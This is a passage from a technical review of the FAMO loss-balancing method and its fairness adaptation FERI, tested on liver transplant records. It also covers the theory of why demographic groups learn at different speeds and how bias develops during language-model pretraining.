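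The losses in operations 1 and 4 have to come from the same examples, because differences between batches could otherwise obscure the effect of a single step. But this means FAMO measures progress on the examples the model has just trained on. A batch may also contain no examples from a small group. The reinforcement learning framework leaves any absent task out of the softmax and the progress calculation for that batch.

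#### Decay

The losses change throughout training, so Liu and colleagues wanted recent rates to count more than old ones. The decay term does this by pulling every logit back towards zero, which makes the shares more equal. Its default value is 0.001.

This decay matters because the rates of improvement are also small. A loss that halves over 1,000 steps falls by about 0.07% per step. Suppose one of two groups keeps improving at this rate and the other does not improve at all. The logits stop changing when δ_i = −γξ_i, which happens at shares of about 58% for the stalled group and 42% for the improving one. Decay then prevents any further correction, however long the gap lasts. A smaller γ allows a larger correction but makes the shares more sensitive to noise.

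Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on γ as a limitation. They tried 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 on four benchmarks, and all three values worked reasonably well on three of the benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of street scenes, one task's loss was close to zero from the beginning, so small changes in the weights produced very different relative rates. They used 0.01 for that benchmark.

#### Memory and time

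Methods that combine separate task gradients store one gradient per task. For a network with 10 million parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes 40 megabytes, so the gradients for 40 tasks take 1.6 gigabytes. FAMO stores a single combined gradient, along with a logit and two losses for each task, so its memory use barely grows with the number of tasks.

FAMO also needs only one backward pass, which computes a gradient, per step. Recomputing the losses requires an extra forward pass, but that takes less computation than a backward pass. Liu and colleagues report a negligible increase in training time over average-loss training on their benchmarks. On a small artificial problem, FAMO was 25 times faster than Nash-MTL, which solves a bargaining problem between the tasks at every step. Liu and colleagues also considered applying the same shortcut to Nash-MTL and another method, CAGrad,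 but each would have needed three forward and backward passes.

The comparison holds when every example is used for every task, which is not the case for demographic groups. Computing separate gradients for adults and children takes one backward pass over the adults' records and another over the children's, together about as much work as one pass over everyone's. FAMO also saves only a modest amount of memory with two to four groups. Its efficiency is therefore a weaker reason to use it on patient groups than on 40 tasks that share the same photographs.

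### One step with numbers

Suppose the loss at the start of a step is 0.60 for adults and 0.40 for children, and the logits are equal, so each group has a share of 0.5. Dividing the shares by the losses gives 0.833 and 1.25, and rescaling these to sum to one gives group weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

The group with the lower loss therefore gets the larger weight, which is the opposite of what worst-group training would do. This happens because the method uses relative rates. The same 0.01 fall in loss is a 2.5% improvement for children but only a 1.7% improvement for adults.

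Suppose the step lowers the adults' loss by 1%, to 0.594, and the children's by 3%, to 0.388. Liu and colleagues' code updates the logits with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.025. Adam rescales each gradient by its recent size, so its first step moves each logit by almost exactly 0.025, whatever the gradient's size.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the step | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Share | 0.500 | 0.500 |
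| Group weight | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Loss after the step | 0.594 | 0.388 |
| Fall in log loss, Δ | 0.0101 | 0.0305 |
| Logit gradient, δ | −0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| New logit | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| New share | 0.512 | 0.488 |
| New group weight | 0.407 | 0.593 |

The adults improved more slowly, so their logit, share and group weight all rise. The children keep the larger group weight because their loss is still much lower.

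The group weights shift towards the slower group only if the logits move far enough. If the logits had stayed at zero, the children's group weight would have risen from 0.600 to 0.605, because their loss fell by a larger proportion and FAMO divides by the loss. The written formula, with β also set to 0.025, would have moved each logit by only 0.00013, too little to reverse that rise. In a two-group step from equal logits, β would have to exceed 2 for the slower group's weight to rise. Adam moves the logits far enough in this example, but anyone who reimplements FAMO with plain gradient descent and the same β could find the group weights moving towards the faster group.

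### Where FAMO can stop

FAMO comes to rest at a fixed point, where neither the parameters nor the logits change any more. Liu and colleagues analyse these points in the limit where both learning rates shrink to zero. The parameters stop changing when

Σ z_i ∇log L_i = 0

The update is then zero, so all the rates are zero too, and only decay still acts on the logits. If γ is positive, the logits stop only when they are all zero, which makes the shares equal. The condition becomes

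Σ ∇log L_i = 0

This holds at every minimum of the sum of the groups' log losses, so with decay, each such minimum is a fixed point.

Without decay, the logits could stop at any values, and FAMO could stop at any Pareto-stationary model. MGDA can likewise converge to any point on the Pareto set (the set of Pareto-optimal models), according to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021).

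Decay can also make progress unequal near the end of training. If the model reaches the Pareto set while the shares are unequal, it drifts along the set as decay pulls the shares back together, and one group's loss rises while another's falls.

The analysis identifies places where FAMO can stop, but it does not prove that training will reach them. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, ran FAMO from several starting points on a small artificial two-task problem, and it ended at different places on the Pareto set. In a test by Varam and AlHajri, also on a small artificial problem, FAMO stopped from all three starting points at a Pareto-stationary model that had not minimised the second loss, although another model minimised both. Weighted sums and MGDA also got stuck. Neither result contradicts the theory, since a complicated loss can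 have many stationary points.

One could also minimise the sum of log losses directly. Liu and colleagues include this as a baseline, and *Multi-Loss Weighting with Coefficient of Variations* (2020) points out that the popular uncertainty weighting method reduces to the same objective when its own parameters are optimal. FAMO outperformed the direct approach on all four of Liu and colleagues' supervised benchmarks. Since the two share these stopping points in theory, the difference probably comes from the path training takes, or from training ending before either method has converged.

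The sum of log losses is the logarithm of their product, so minimising one minimises the other. At a minimum on the Pareto set, any small change that lowers one of two groups' losses by 1% raises the other's by about 1%. Nothing in this condition requires the losses to be equal. Compare two possible models:

| Adults' loss | Children's loss | Average | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
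| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The two models score the same under average-loss training. The one with equal losses scores better under worst-group training, and the one with unequal losses scores better under the sum of log losses. In general, among models with the same average loss, the product of the losses is largest when they are equal, so minimising the product, or equivalently the sum of logs, favours unequal losses. FAMO's decay therefore doesn't push the final losses towards equality, and can push them further apart.

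To improve the worst-performing tasks, weighting tasks by current performance may work better than FAMO. The robotics framework trained one model on 40 simulated tasks and compared FAMO with a rule that gives more weight to tasks with below-average success. Average success was 82.3% with FAMO and 90.1% with the success-based rule. On the ten longest tasks, it was 53.3% with FAMO and 70.0% with the success-based rule. The comparison is not entirely even, because FAMO reweighted only the part of the model that predicts future rewards, while the success-based rule also reweighted the part that chooses actions.

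## The FERI algorithm and its test on liver transplant patients

Li and colleagues released FERI in October 2023 and revised it in August 2024. It keeps FAMO's update almost unchanged. It differs mostly in using demographic groups instead of tasks, a network designed for tabular data, and less frequent changes to the group weights.

### Changes to FAMO

The network is a TabTransformer, which adapts the transformer, the design behind large language models, to tabular data. It turns each categorical feature, such as blood group or diagnosis, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Transformer layers then adjust each embedding based on the others, so the same diagnosis can be represented differently in patients with different blood groups. Numerical features, such as laboratory results, skip these layers and join the embeddings afterwards. The combined list goes to the output head for the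 patient's group.

FAMO adjusts its logits after every training step, while FERI's published procedure adjusts them once per epoch (one full pass through the data). Read literally, the procedure also updates the network only once per epoch, using losses over the whole training set. The measured rates are then much less noisy, because the children's loss is averaged over roughly 9,900 patients and the same patients appear before and after the update. However, there are fewer chances to correct an imbalance. Li and colleagues found FERI's loss curves "curlier" than the baseline's and attribute this to the epoch-by-epoch adjustment.

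FERI does not adjust for loss floors, so it treats every group's loss as if it could fall to zero. In FAMO's pseudocode, Liu and colleagues suggest subtracting each task's floor from its loss, but they explain in a footnote that in practice they add a constant of about 0.00000001 to avoid dividing by zero. FERI adds the same constant, which changes the relative rate by about two parts in a hundred million when the loss is 0.5.

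After trying values from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², Li and colleagues set the decay to 10⁻⁶ for gender and age and 10⁻⁷ for race and ethnicity, much weaker than FAMO's default of 0.001. A weaker decay makes sense because the losses fell slowly. In the gender experiment, both losses reached 0.5 by about the 300th epoch. Their logarithms fell by about 0.0011 per epoch if the losses started near 0.693. If one group improved 10% faster than the other, the logit gradient at equal shares would be about 0.00003. The default decay term for a logit of 1 would be 0.001, so the default would have kept the shares nearly equal.

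The logit learning rates (0.11 for gender, 0.10 for age and 0.08 for race) are harder to reconcile with the printed algorithm, because they are far below the value of 2 required for its formula to shift group weight towards the slower of two groups.

Suppose two groups start at a loss of 0.693, and one falls to 0.60 while the other falls to 0.50. With a logit learning rate of 0.10, the printed formula would move the shares only to 50.2% for the slower group and 49.8% for the faster one. Dividing by the losses would then give the slower group 46% of the group weight and the faster group 54%, the opposite of what FERI is meant to do.

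Li and colleagues probably updated the logits with Adam, because they cite FAMO's code, which does so, and they call one of their settings "weight decay", a common option in such optimisers. But anyone who implemented FERI from the printed formula would get something close to minimising the sum of the log losses.

### The transplant records

The data come from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, the US national transplant system, which the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) maintained. They cover 160,360 liver recipients from 1987 to 2018, with 52 recipient features and 65 donor features.

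Earlier in 2023, members of the same team used these records to predict five complications of transplantation. *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Approach for Fairly Predicting Post-Liver Transplant Risk Factors* (Li, Jiang and Zhang, 2023) lists 52 recipient and 65 donor features, including the recipient's age group, gender and ethnicity. If FERI used the same list, as seems likely, the patient's group was an input to its network and also determined which head was used.

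The group counts in Li and colleagues' FERI table add up to 158,449 patients, 1,911 fewer than the full dataset. Li, Jiang and Zhang help explain the difference, because they count exactly 1,911 patients whose race is "Other", a category for which FERI has no head.

The outcome is whether the graft failed, with no fixed period of follow-up. A liver transplanted in 1987 had three decades to fail, while one transplanted in 2018 had months. Differences between groups' failure rates may therefore partly reflect when their members had transplants.

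Li and colleagues tested FERI by five-fold cross-validation, each time using 60% of patients for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They ran separate experiments for gender, age and race, each with its own set of heads, so no single model was trained to be fair on all three.

Combining the attributes would produce 16 groups (two genders, two age groups and four racial or ethnic groups). If the proportions of girls and children were the same in every racial group, there would be only about 250 Asian girls, too few to train a head reliably.

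Correcting bias on one attribute can also worsen bias on another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reweighted surgical patients by the deprivation of their neighbourhood, which increased racial bias. Reweighting by language created a new bias. The ratio between language groups' false positive rates, which would be 1 if they were equal, fell from 0.84 to 0.29. FERI could have similar side effects, and its gender experiment would not reveal them because it does not measure the gaps by race or age.

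### The fairness results

FERI reduced the average gap in all six comparisons:

| Attribute | Measure | Average-loss training | FERI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Demographic parity gap | 0.0046 | 0.0013 | 72% |
| Gender | Equalized odds gap | 0.0245 | 0.0165 | 33% |
| Age | Demographic parity gap | 0.0777 | 0.0526 | 32% |
| Age | Equalized odds gap | 0.0833 | 0.0496 | 40% |
| Race and ethnicity | Demographic parity gap | 0.1156 | 0.1028 | 11% |
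| Race and ethnicity | Equalized odds gap | 0.1910 | 0.1714 | 10% |

The gap fell in 29 of the 30 results, which come from six comparisons with five folds each. The exception was gender parity in the fifth fold, where the gap rose from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The folds share much of their training data, so they are not independent trials, but the results are still reasonable evidence that FERI, with tuned settings, reduced the gaps on these records.

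The abstract's most prominent result, a 71.74% reduction in the gender parity gap, is the least important in the table. The baseline's gap was about 46 flags per 10,000 patients, and FERI reduced it to 13.

Even the baseline's average gender gap of 0.0046 may be mostly chance. Each test set contained about 19,900 men and 11,800 women. If a model flagged 40% of patients and had no underlying gender gap, random differences between the men and women in the test set would still produce an average gap of about 0.0045.

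The age results are the most convincing. The baseline gaps were too large to be due to chance, and both fell by about a third or more. But the size of the improvement varied widely between folds, with the equalized odds gap falling by only 0.007 in the first and by 0.067 in the second.

FERI reduced the gaps least for race and ethnicity, where they were largest. Most of the improvement in equalized odds came from two folds, in which the gap fell by 31% and 14%. In the other three it fell by less than 2%. After FERI, the average equalized odds gap for race was still twice the gap for age before FERI.

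### Parity gaps and true failure rates

A smaller parity gap is not automatically better, because the groups' grafts did not fail equally often. The true differences are close to the baseline's parity gaps:

| Attribute | Largest true difference in failure rates | Parity gap, average-loss training | Parity gap, FERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0020 | 0.0046 | 0.0013 |
| Age | 0.0884 | 0.0777 | 0.0526 |
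| Race and ethnicity | 0.1182 | 0.1156 | 0.1028 |

For age and race, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would have a larger parity gap than either of the tested models. So how small should the gap be? For an imperfect model, the share of a group that it flags is

share flagged = true positive rate × failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − failure rate)

If the two error rates are the same in every group, subtracting one group's share from another's gives

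parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in failure rates

Suppose a model flags 70% of failed grafts and 35% of surviving ones in every group, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.74. Its equalized odds gap is zero, but its parity gap is 0.35 × 0.0884 = 0.031 for age and 0.041 for race. Smaller parity gaps would require unequal error rates, for example by wrongly flagging more children whose grafts survived.

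This supports a fairly favourable reading of FERI's age result. The parity gap fell towards 0.031 without going below it, and the equalized odds gap also fell. The model's error rates probably became more similar across age groups, which lowered the parity gap. For race, the remaining parity gap of 0.103 is well above what equal error rates would produce.

Even with equal error rates, a doctor could not interpret a flag in the same way for adults and children if their failure rates differ. In the same example, 60% of flagged adults would lose their grafts but only 51% of flagged children would. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* states more generally that a model cannot have both equal error rates and risk scores that mean the same thing in every group when the groups' outcome rates differ. Li and colleagues measured whether error rates were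 equal, but not whether risk scores meant the same thing in every group.

Whether parity is desirable depends on what happens to a flagged patient. In *Fairly Predicting Graft Failure in Liver Transplant for Organ Assigning*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2023) justify it by assuming that hospitals allocate organs according to predicted failure. A flag then counts against a patient, and flagging equal shares of each group gives the groups similar access to organs. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) avoids this assumption by applying parity directly to the patients a model would select for a kidney. But if doctors used the flags to decide who needs closer monitoring after surgery, flagging equal shares could leave some high-risk adults without it.

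### The loss from failure rates alone

Unequal failure rates also affect the losses that FERI tries to balance. Consider a model that knows nothing about a patient except the group, and always predicts that group's failure rate p. A fraction p of patients have the loss −ln p and the rest have −ln(1 − p), so the group loss is

L(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For adults, this is 0.4283 × 0.848 + 0.5717 × 0.559 = 0.683. For children, it is 0.3399 × 1.079 + 0.6601 × 0.415 = 0.641. The same calculation for all eight groups gives:

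| Group | Patients | Failure rate | Loss from the failure rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 99,557 | 41.84% | 0.680 |
| Women | 58,892 | 42.04% | 0.680 |
| Adults | 142,000 | 42.83% | 0.683 |
| Children | 16,449 | 33.99% | 0.641 |
| White | 115,783 | 43.24% | 0.684 |
| Black | 15,180 | 44.77% | 0.688 |
| Hispanic | 21,028 | 35.31% | 0.649 |
| Asian | 6,458 | 32.95% | 0.634 |

No constant prediction can achieve a lower loss than these values. The loss is highest when failure and survival are equally likely, and it falls as one becomes more likely than the other.

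Li and colleagues say the children's group progresses fast because it is easier to optimise, and add that small groups often train faster but less robustly. The children's lower failure rate could also explain at least the early part of their lead. FERI cannot distinguish progress due to a lower failure rate from other progress, so it would shift weight to adults.

It also changes what equal progress means. If both groups start at 0.693 and improve at the same relative rate, their losses stay equal. When both reach 0.60, the adults' loss is 12% below what the model would get by predicting the adults' overall failure rate for every adult, while the children's loss is only 6% below the equivalent figure for children. By this measure, the model has learned about half as much from the children's individual features as from the adults', even though FERI counts their progress as equal.

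Gender avoids this complication because men and women have almost the same failure rate, but that also makes it an easy test. Li and colleagues' main example of uniform progress is that the male and female losses both reached 0.5 at about the same epoch, which is less impressive for two such similar groups.

### Accuracy

Li and colleagues report that FERI's AUROC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) were close to the baseline's in every group, with AUROC always above 0.7 and AUPRC always above 0.6. Precision is the share of flagged patients whose grafts failed. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the failure rate, about 0.33 for Asian patients and 0.45 for Black patients, so the models did clearly better than that.

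An AUROC above 0.7 is respectable but unremarkable for this problem. Using records of the same 160,360 recipients, Ding and colleagues got 0.777 from logistic regression, one of the simplest prediction methods, and 0.809 from boosted decision trees. The comparison is rough because their figures are averages over all patients, while FERI's are for individual groups, and their models used 80 features.

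AUROCs in other studies vary with the data and the prediction period. *Artificial intelligence in hepatology* describes models of five-year graft survival, trained on 39,189 American donor-recipient pairs, that reached only 0.60 to 0.65. *Artificial Intelligence in Post-Liver Transplantation* includes graft models with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81.

Because the AUROCs stayed stable, FERI probably did not reduce the gaps simply by learning less. However, stable AUROCs do not rule out other harms to the predictions. Raising every child's predicted risk by the same amount would leave the children's AUROC unchanged, but it would change how many children the model flags, the errors it makes, and the meaning of its risk scores. Such shifts can easily happen because each group has its own head, which can raise or lower all of that group's predictions.

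This suggests a simpler alternative, which is to train the baseline as usual and then choose a different flagging threshold for each group. That would reduce the fairness gaps without changing any group's AUROC. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this kind of adjustment in 2016, and without a comparison against it, it is hard to know whether changing the training was necessary.

### Missing comparisons

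Li and colleagues compared FERI only with average-loss training. This baseline already weights groups equally, so in the race experiment each Asian patient counts about 18 times as much as each White patient. They say that FERI keeps training from favouring large groups for their size, but the baseline does this too. Also testing a plain average over patients would have shown how much equal group weighting had already achieved.

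Group weighting may have greatly reduced the gender parity gap of FERI's baseline, which was 0.0046. Ding and colleagues' three standard models had gaps several times as large on the same records, between 0.017 and 0.021. The models and features also differed, so group weighting is only one possible reason for the smaller gap.

Two other natural comparisons are worst-group training, which minimises the highest group loss, and fixed weights that a developer chooses by search. The second matters because Li and colleagues tuned FERI's decay and logit learning rate separately for each attribute, while the baseline had no equivalent settings to tune. They acknowledge that FERI is sensitive to these choices and often needs retuning for a new dataset. Some of FERI's advantage could come from having more versions to choose from.

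The study also does not isolate the part of FERI that equalises rates. Li and colleagues call their comparison an ablation study, a test that removes components of a method to see which ones matter. But FERI differs from the baseline in two ways, because it divides each group's share by its loss and also adjusts the shares according to recent progress. Holding the logits at zero would have removed the adjustment for progress while keeping the division by loss. If the gaps had fallen just as much, equal rates of improvement would not have been the reason.

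### Related transplant models and later work

The same team had already tried a more direct approach in their model of five complications. Li, Jiang and Zhang took the highest share of positive predictions in any group, subtracted the average share across groups, and added the difference to the training loss, so that any departure from parity increased the loss. A second version penalized departures from equalized odds in the same way.

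The penalty nearly eliminated the gaps. For rejection, in which the recipient's immune system attacks the new liver, the parity gap between adults and children fell 98%, from 0.1642 to 0.0039, and the equalized odds gap fell 93%, from 0.3058 to 0.0222. These reductions are far larger than any FERI achieved for graft failure. The comparison isn't fair because the outcomes differ, but anyone who only wanted a small gap would have reason to start with the penalty.

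The rejection example also shows why a small gap can be a poor goal. In the records, 39.13% of children had a rejection, compared with 21.97% of adults, a true difference of 17.16 percentage points. Li, Jiang and Zhang report that before the penalty, about 70% of adults but only 10% of children had a predicted risk of 0.25 or less. After it, about 60% of both groups did. The penalty had removed from the predictions most of a real difference in risk that a doctor would presumably want to know about. Their main tables give the model's AUROC before the penalty but not after it.

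Ding and colleagues predicted graft failure itself and penalised differences between the majority group's average prediction and the average for all patients. Compared with boosted trees, their model lowered the racial parity gap from 0.637 to 0.597 and the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.792. Their racial gaps are not comparable with FERI's because they used more racial categories, some of them very small, which can inflate the largest difference, and because they defined the equalized odds gap as the larger of its two components instead of the sum.

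As of December 2026, no replication of FERI on other data appears to have been published, nor any report of a hospital using it. This is common in the field. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models built from health records and found that none of the models had been used in real-world care.

Liver allocation would be a demanding first application. According to an April 2023 meeting summary (UNOS, 2023), the UNOS liver committee had decided to leave post-transplant survival out of the first version of a new allocation system. The committee thought the available models did not predict survival well enough, and that the existing system already took survival into account in other ways. Many people objected during the public consultation, and the committee discussed the question again.

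## Why groups learn at different speeds

FERI gives more weight to groups whose losses fall slowly, which makes sense if those groups tend to finish with higher losses. But *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a model simple enough to solve exactly, the group that learns faster at first can finish with the higher loss.

### Two groups and one classifier

In the model, each example is a list of numerical features with a label of +1 or −1. Each of the two groups has examples that form a round (Gaussian) cloud with its own centre and variance. Each group also has its own flat boundary separating the +1 labels from the −1 labels. Even if the two boundaries are similar, one linear classifier generally can't label every example correctly unless they are identical.

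The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the features. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between output and label, using one new example at each step. Each update is noisy because it relies on a single example, but the noise averages out as the number of features grows. Training then follows a small set of differential equations. Jain and colleagues solved these equations, and their solution closely matched a simulation with 1,000 features.

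They say that the classifier favours whichever group has the lower loss. Three properties of the data take turns in deciding which group that is:

- **Label imbalance.** If the clouds have different centres and most of a group's labels are the same, the classifier can lower the loss by linking the group's location to its commoner label. The children's lower failure rate in the transplant data is an imbalance of this kind.
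- **Variance.** Examples far from the centre produce larger outputs for the same weights, so a small change to the classifier lowers their loss more.
- **Share of the data.** Late in training, the classifier settles closer to the rule of the group with more data, unless that group's variance is much smaller.

In one example, the larger group had 75% of the data, a variance of 0.1 and labels split about 67 to 33. The smaller group had 25%, a variance of 0.5 and labels split 56 to 44. The classifier went through all three phases, favouring the larger group, then the higher-variance group, then the larger group again. The centres were very far apart, so the classifier learned the label imbalance about 500 times as fast as it learned the labelling rules.

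### Early speed and final preference

When both clouds have the same centre, at the origin, there is no label imbalance and the results become simple. Let σ be a group's standard deviation (the square root of its variance) and ρ its share of the data. If the weights start at zero and the learning rate is small, the ratio of the groups' initial speeds is

speed₁ / speed₂ ≈ σ₁ / σ₂

The approximation is good when the two rules are similar. The exact ratio lies between κσ₁/σ₂ and σ₁/(κσ₂), where κ is the cosine of the angle between the rules and equals 1 when they are identical. Changing the groups' shares can move the ratio only within this range.

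They matter much more at the end of training. The final classifier favours group 1 if

ρ₁σ₁ > ρ₂σ₂

Suppose a small group has 20% of the data and a variance of 1, while a large group has 80% and a variance of 0.25. The standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the small group should learn about twice as fast. But the products are 0.2 and 0.4, so the final classifier should favour the large group. With κ = 0.9, the formulas give these losses:

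| Progress from the initial to the final weights | Small group's loss | Large group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 84% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.59 | 0.42 |

The small group's loss initially falls 1.93 times as fast as the large group's. It then reaches a minimum, rises, and crosses the large group's loss. Both losses start at 1, and a linear classifier trained on either group alone could reach a loss of 0.36, so neither different starting points nor different lowest achievable losses can explain this.

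The explanation lies in the formula for a group's loss:

L = 1 − 1.60σR + σ²Q

R measures how far the classifier points in the direction of the group's rule, and Q is the classifier's squared length. Early in training Q is small, so the middle term dominates. That term is proportional to σ, which gives the small group its early lead. As the classifier grows, the last term reaches a similar size, and for the same Q it is four times as large for the small group. The small group's loss is lowest when Q is 0.58 and the large group's when Q is 2.49. Training ends with Q at 1.37, so the classifier is too long for the small group and too short for the large one.

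The two groups' losses therefore cross without their error rates crossing. In this simplified case, the classifier's weight vector points in the same direction almost from the start and only gets longer, which doesn't change the sign of any output. Throughout training, the classifier misclassifies about 9.6% of the small group and 4.7% of the large one, even while the small group's loss is lower. Squared loss also penalises correct answers for being too large, so an output of 3 for a label of +1 has the right sign but a loss of 4.

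Error rates can cross in less simplified versions of the model. When Jain and colleagues separated the centres and trained a small neural network, the groups' ranking reversed twice on both loss and error rate.

### Correcting the early difference

A rate-equalising method would respond to the small group's early lead by moving weight to the large group. In this model, with a small learning rate, multiplying a group's loss by a weight affects the final classifier in the same way as changing the group's share of the data. The effect of moving weight can therefore be calculated for the same two groups:

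| Small group's share of the weight | Ratio of initial speeds (small to large) | Small group's final loss | Large group's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.87 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 1.93 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 33% | 2.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 2.07 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The small group learns about twice as fast as the large group in every row, but its final loss ranges from well below the large group's to more than double it. Early speed is therefore a poor indicator of which group needs help.

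Taking weight away from a group that is learning quickly can widen or narrow the final gap, depending on the starting weights. If every example counts equally, the small group starts with 20% of the weight, and halving that would increase the final gap from 0.17 to 0.41. If the two groups count equally, as in FERI's baseline, the small group starts with 50%, and moving weight away from it narrows the gap until its share falls to a third.

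These figures assume that the new weights stay fixed. A method that kept adjusting them would shift weight back to the small group once its loss began to rise, because that group would then be the slow one. How much of the early correction remained at the end would depend on how quickly the method reacted.

### Crossings in image classifiers

Jain and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They first trained a network with 200 hidden units to detect whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset had been rotated. Digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, and brightness stood in for standard deviation. One group was five times as bright but made up only 10% of the data, so the product of relative brightness and share of the data was 0.10 for the bright group and 0.18 for the other. Averaged over 100 runs, the network favoured the bright group first and the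 larger group later, as the theory predicts. When they made rotation more common in one group, a second crossing appeared.

The next test used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the four brightest of eight classes in one group and the four darkest in the other. With 80% of the data in the dark group, the network favoured the bright group before switching to the dark one. When the groups' shares of the data varied, the training curves nearly overlapped until late in training, which supports the claim that these shares matter mainly at the end.

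Both experiments were designed to resemble the theory, so they show that crossings can happen in neural networks but not how often they do. CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, provides a less contrived test. The network had to predict one attribute, such as whether someone wore glasses, while another attribute, such as bags under the eyes, defined the groups. For three pairs of attributes, the group with the higher accuracy changed during training. But these three were chosen as illustrations, and several other pairs had no crossing. Each result is also an average of only four runs, and each run trained only the last layer of an existing network.

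### Limits of the model and other causes

The theory covers a linear classifier, two groups and data that never repeat, but FERI's network was trained on the same children's data hundreds of times and could have memorised some of it. Its groups also compete only for the weights in the shared layers, not for every weight as in the theoretical model.

Crossings persisted in networks with up to five layers, and with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, but which group the network favoured at the end depended on ordinary training settings. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the network favour the higher-variance group, because that group does better when the classifier's weights are small. A high learning rate has the opposite effect, because it raises the final loss more for groups with high variance.

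The optimiser also affects learning speed. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text. With stochastic gradient descent, the loss on rare words barely fell, while Adam reduced it for both common and rare words. They illustrate the reason with an example in which each class has its own parameter. At a learning rate of 1, ten steps of gradient descent remove 65% of the parameter's error for a class that makes up 10% of the data, but only 1% for a class that makes up 0.1%. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which largely removes this dependence on frequency. The classes in this study are words, but a model could be slow to learn a group of people with rare features for the same reason. If so, changing the optimiser might be simpler than adding a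 fairness constraint.

Slow early progress is sometimes a warning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses data in which a misleading feature points to the correct label for a majority of examples and the wrong one for a minority. It proves that if this feature is strong enough, the minority's loss at first rises above its starting value of 0.693 while the majority's falls. The minority's learning can then speed up, whereas the majority's slows from the start. Giving the minority more weight early on seems sensible here, because its examples expose the misleading feature.

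### Gaps during the training of larger models

The most direct test in a large model would be to track its loss on different groups of people throughout training. Recent studies have mostly tracked other measures, such as answers about men and women or accuracy in different languages, but they show that gaps can open at very different times.

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B for the gender of workers described in short sentences. The model's performance on questions with the answers "male" and "female" diverged only after about 80,000 of 143,000 training steps, when it began to improve on the "male" questions. Stopping there would have reduced their measure of the gap from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on a general language test by 1.7%. Equalising progress on the two answers early in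 training would have done little about the gap, because it had not yet appeared.

Gaps between kinds of knowledge can also appear late in training. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, sorted test questions by how much their likelihood varied between models trained on web text from different years. Early in training, six other models did about equally well on the most and least variable questions. By the end, they scored 7.3 points higher on the most variable ones, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Adjusting for several measures of difficulty reduced the gap to 1.4 points, so much of it may be because the most variable questions were easier.

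Stereotypes appear much earlier. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether more than 780 saved models preferred stereotyped sentences to matched alternatives. In a one-billion-parameter model, the preference rose most sharply during roughly the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable. They also compared ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. The overall score on one benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points between runs, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Patel and colleagues' late gap comes from a single training run, so its timing could be partly due to chance.

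Languages are the clearest case of groups that stop improving early and stay behind. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a seven-billion-parameter model on the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off before step 2,000, while Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. English reached about 80% by step 50,000 and then barely changed, well ahead of most other languages. Across all languages, how often a fact appeared in the training data correlated strongly (0.93) with whether the model could recall it. If a language has stalled because its text contains few of the facts, giving that text more weight may not help much.

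Increasing model size alone does not seem to close language gaps. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared open-weight models of different sizes on questions that did not depend on regional knowledge. Larger models were more accurate, but the paper found no reliable evidence that they had a smaller gap between English and the other languages.

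## Equal progress compared with equal final error

Even if a method made every group improve at the same rate at every step, the groups' final losses would still depend on where they started and on how the method measured improvement.

### What equal rates preserve

If adults and children have the same relative rate of improvement r_t, a step multiplies both losses by 1 − r_t. This factor cancels from their ratio:

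L_adults(t+1) / L_children(t+1) = (1 − r_t) L_adults(t) / [(1 − r_t) L_children(t)] = L_adults(t) / L_children(t)

If both groups' excess losses fall by the same proportion at each step, the ratio between them stays constant, even if that proportion changes from step to step. If their losses instead fall by the same absolute amount, the gap between them stays constant.

Equal relative or absolute rates of improvement produce equal final losses only if the losses start equal or relative progress takes both to zero. Equal rates in excess loss don't guarantee equal final losses even from an equal start. For example, if two groups start at 0.693 and have floors of 0.50 and 0.40, halving each excess loss brings them to about 0.60 and 0.55.

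Now suppose the adults' loss is 0.60 and the children's is 0.40, with floors of 0.30 and 0.04:

| | Adults' loss | Children's loss | Gap | Ratio |
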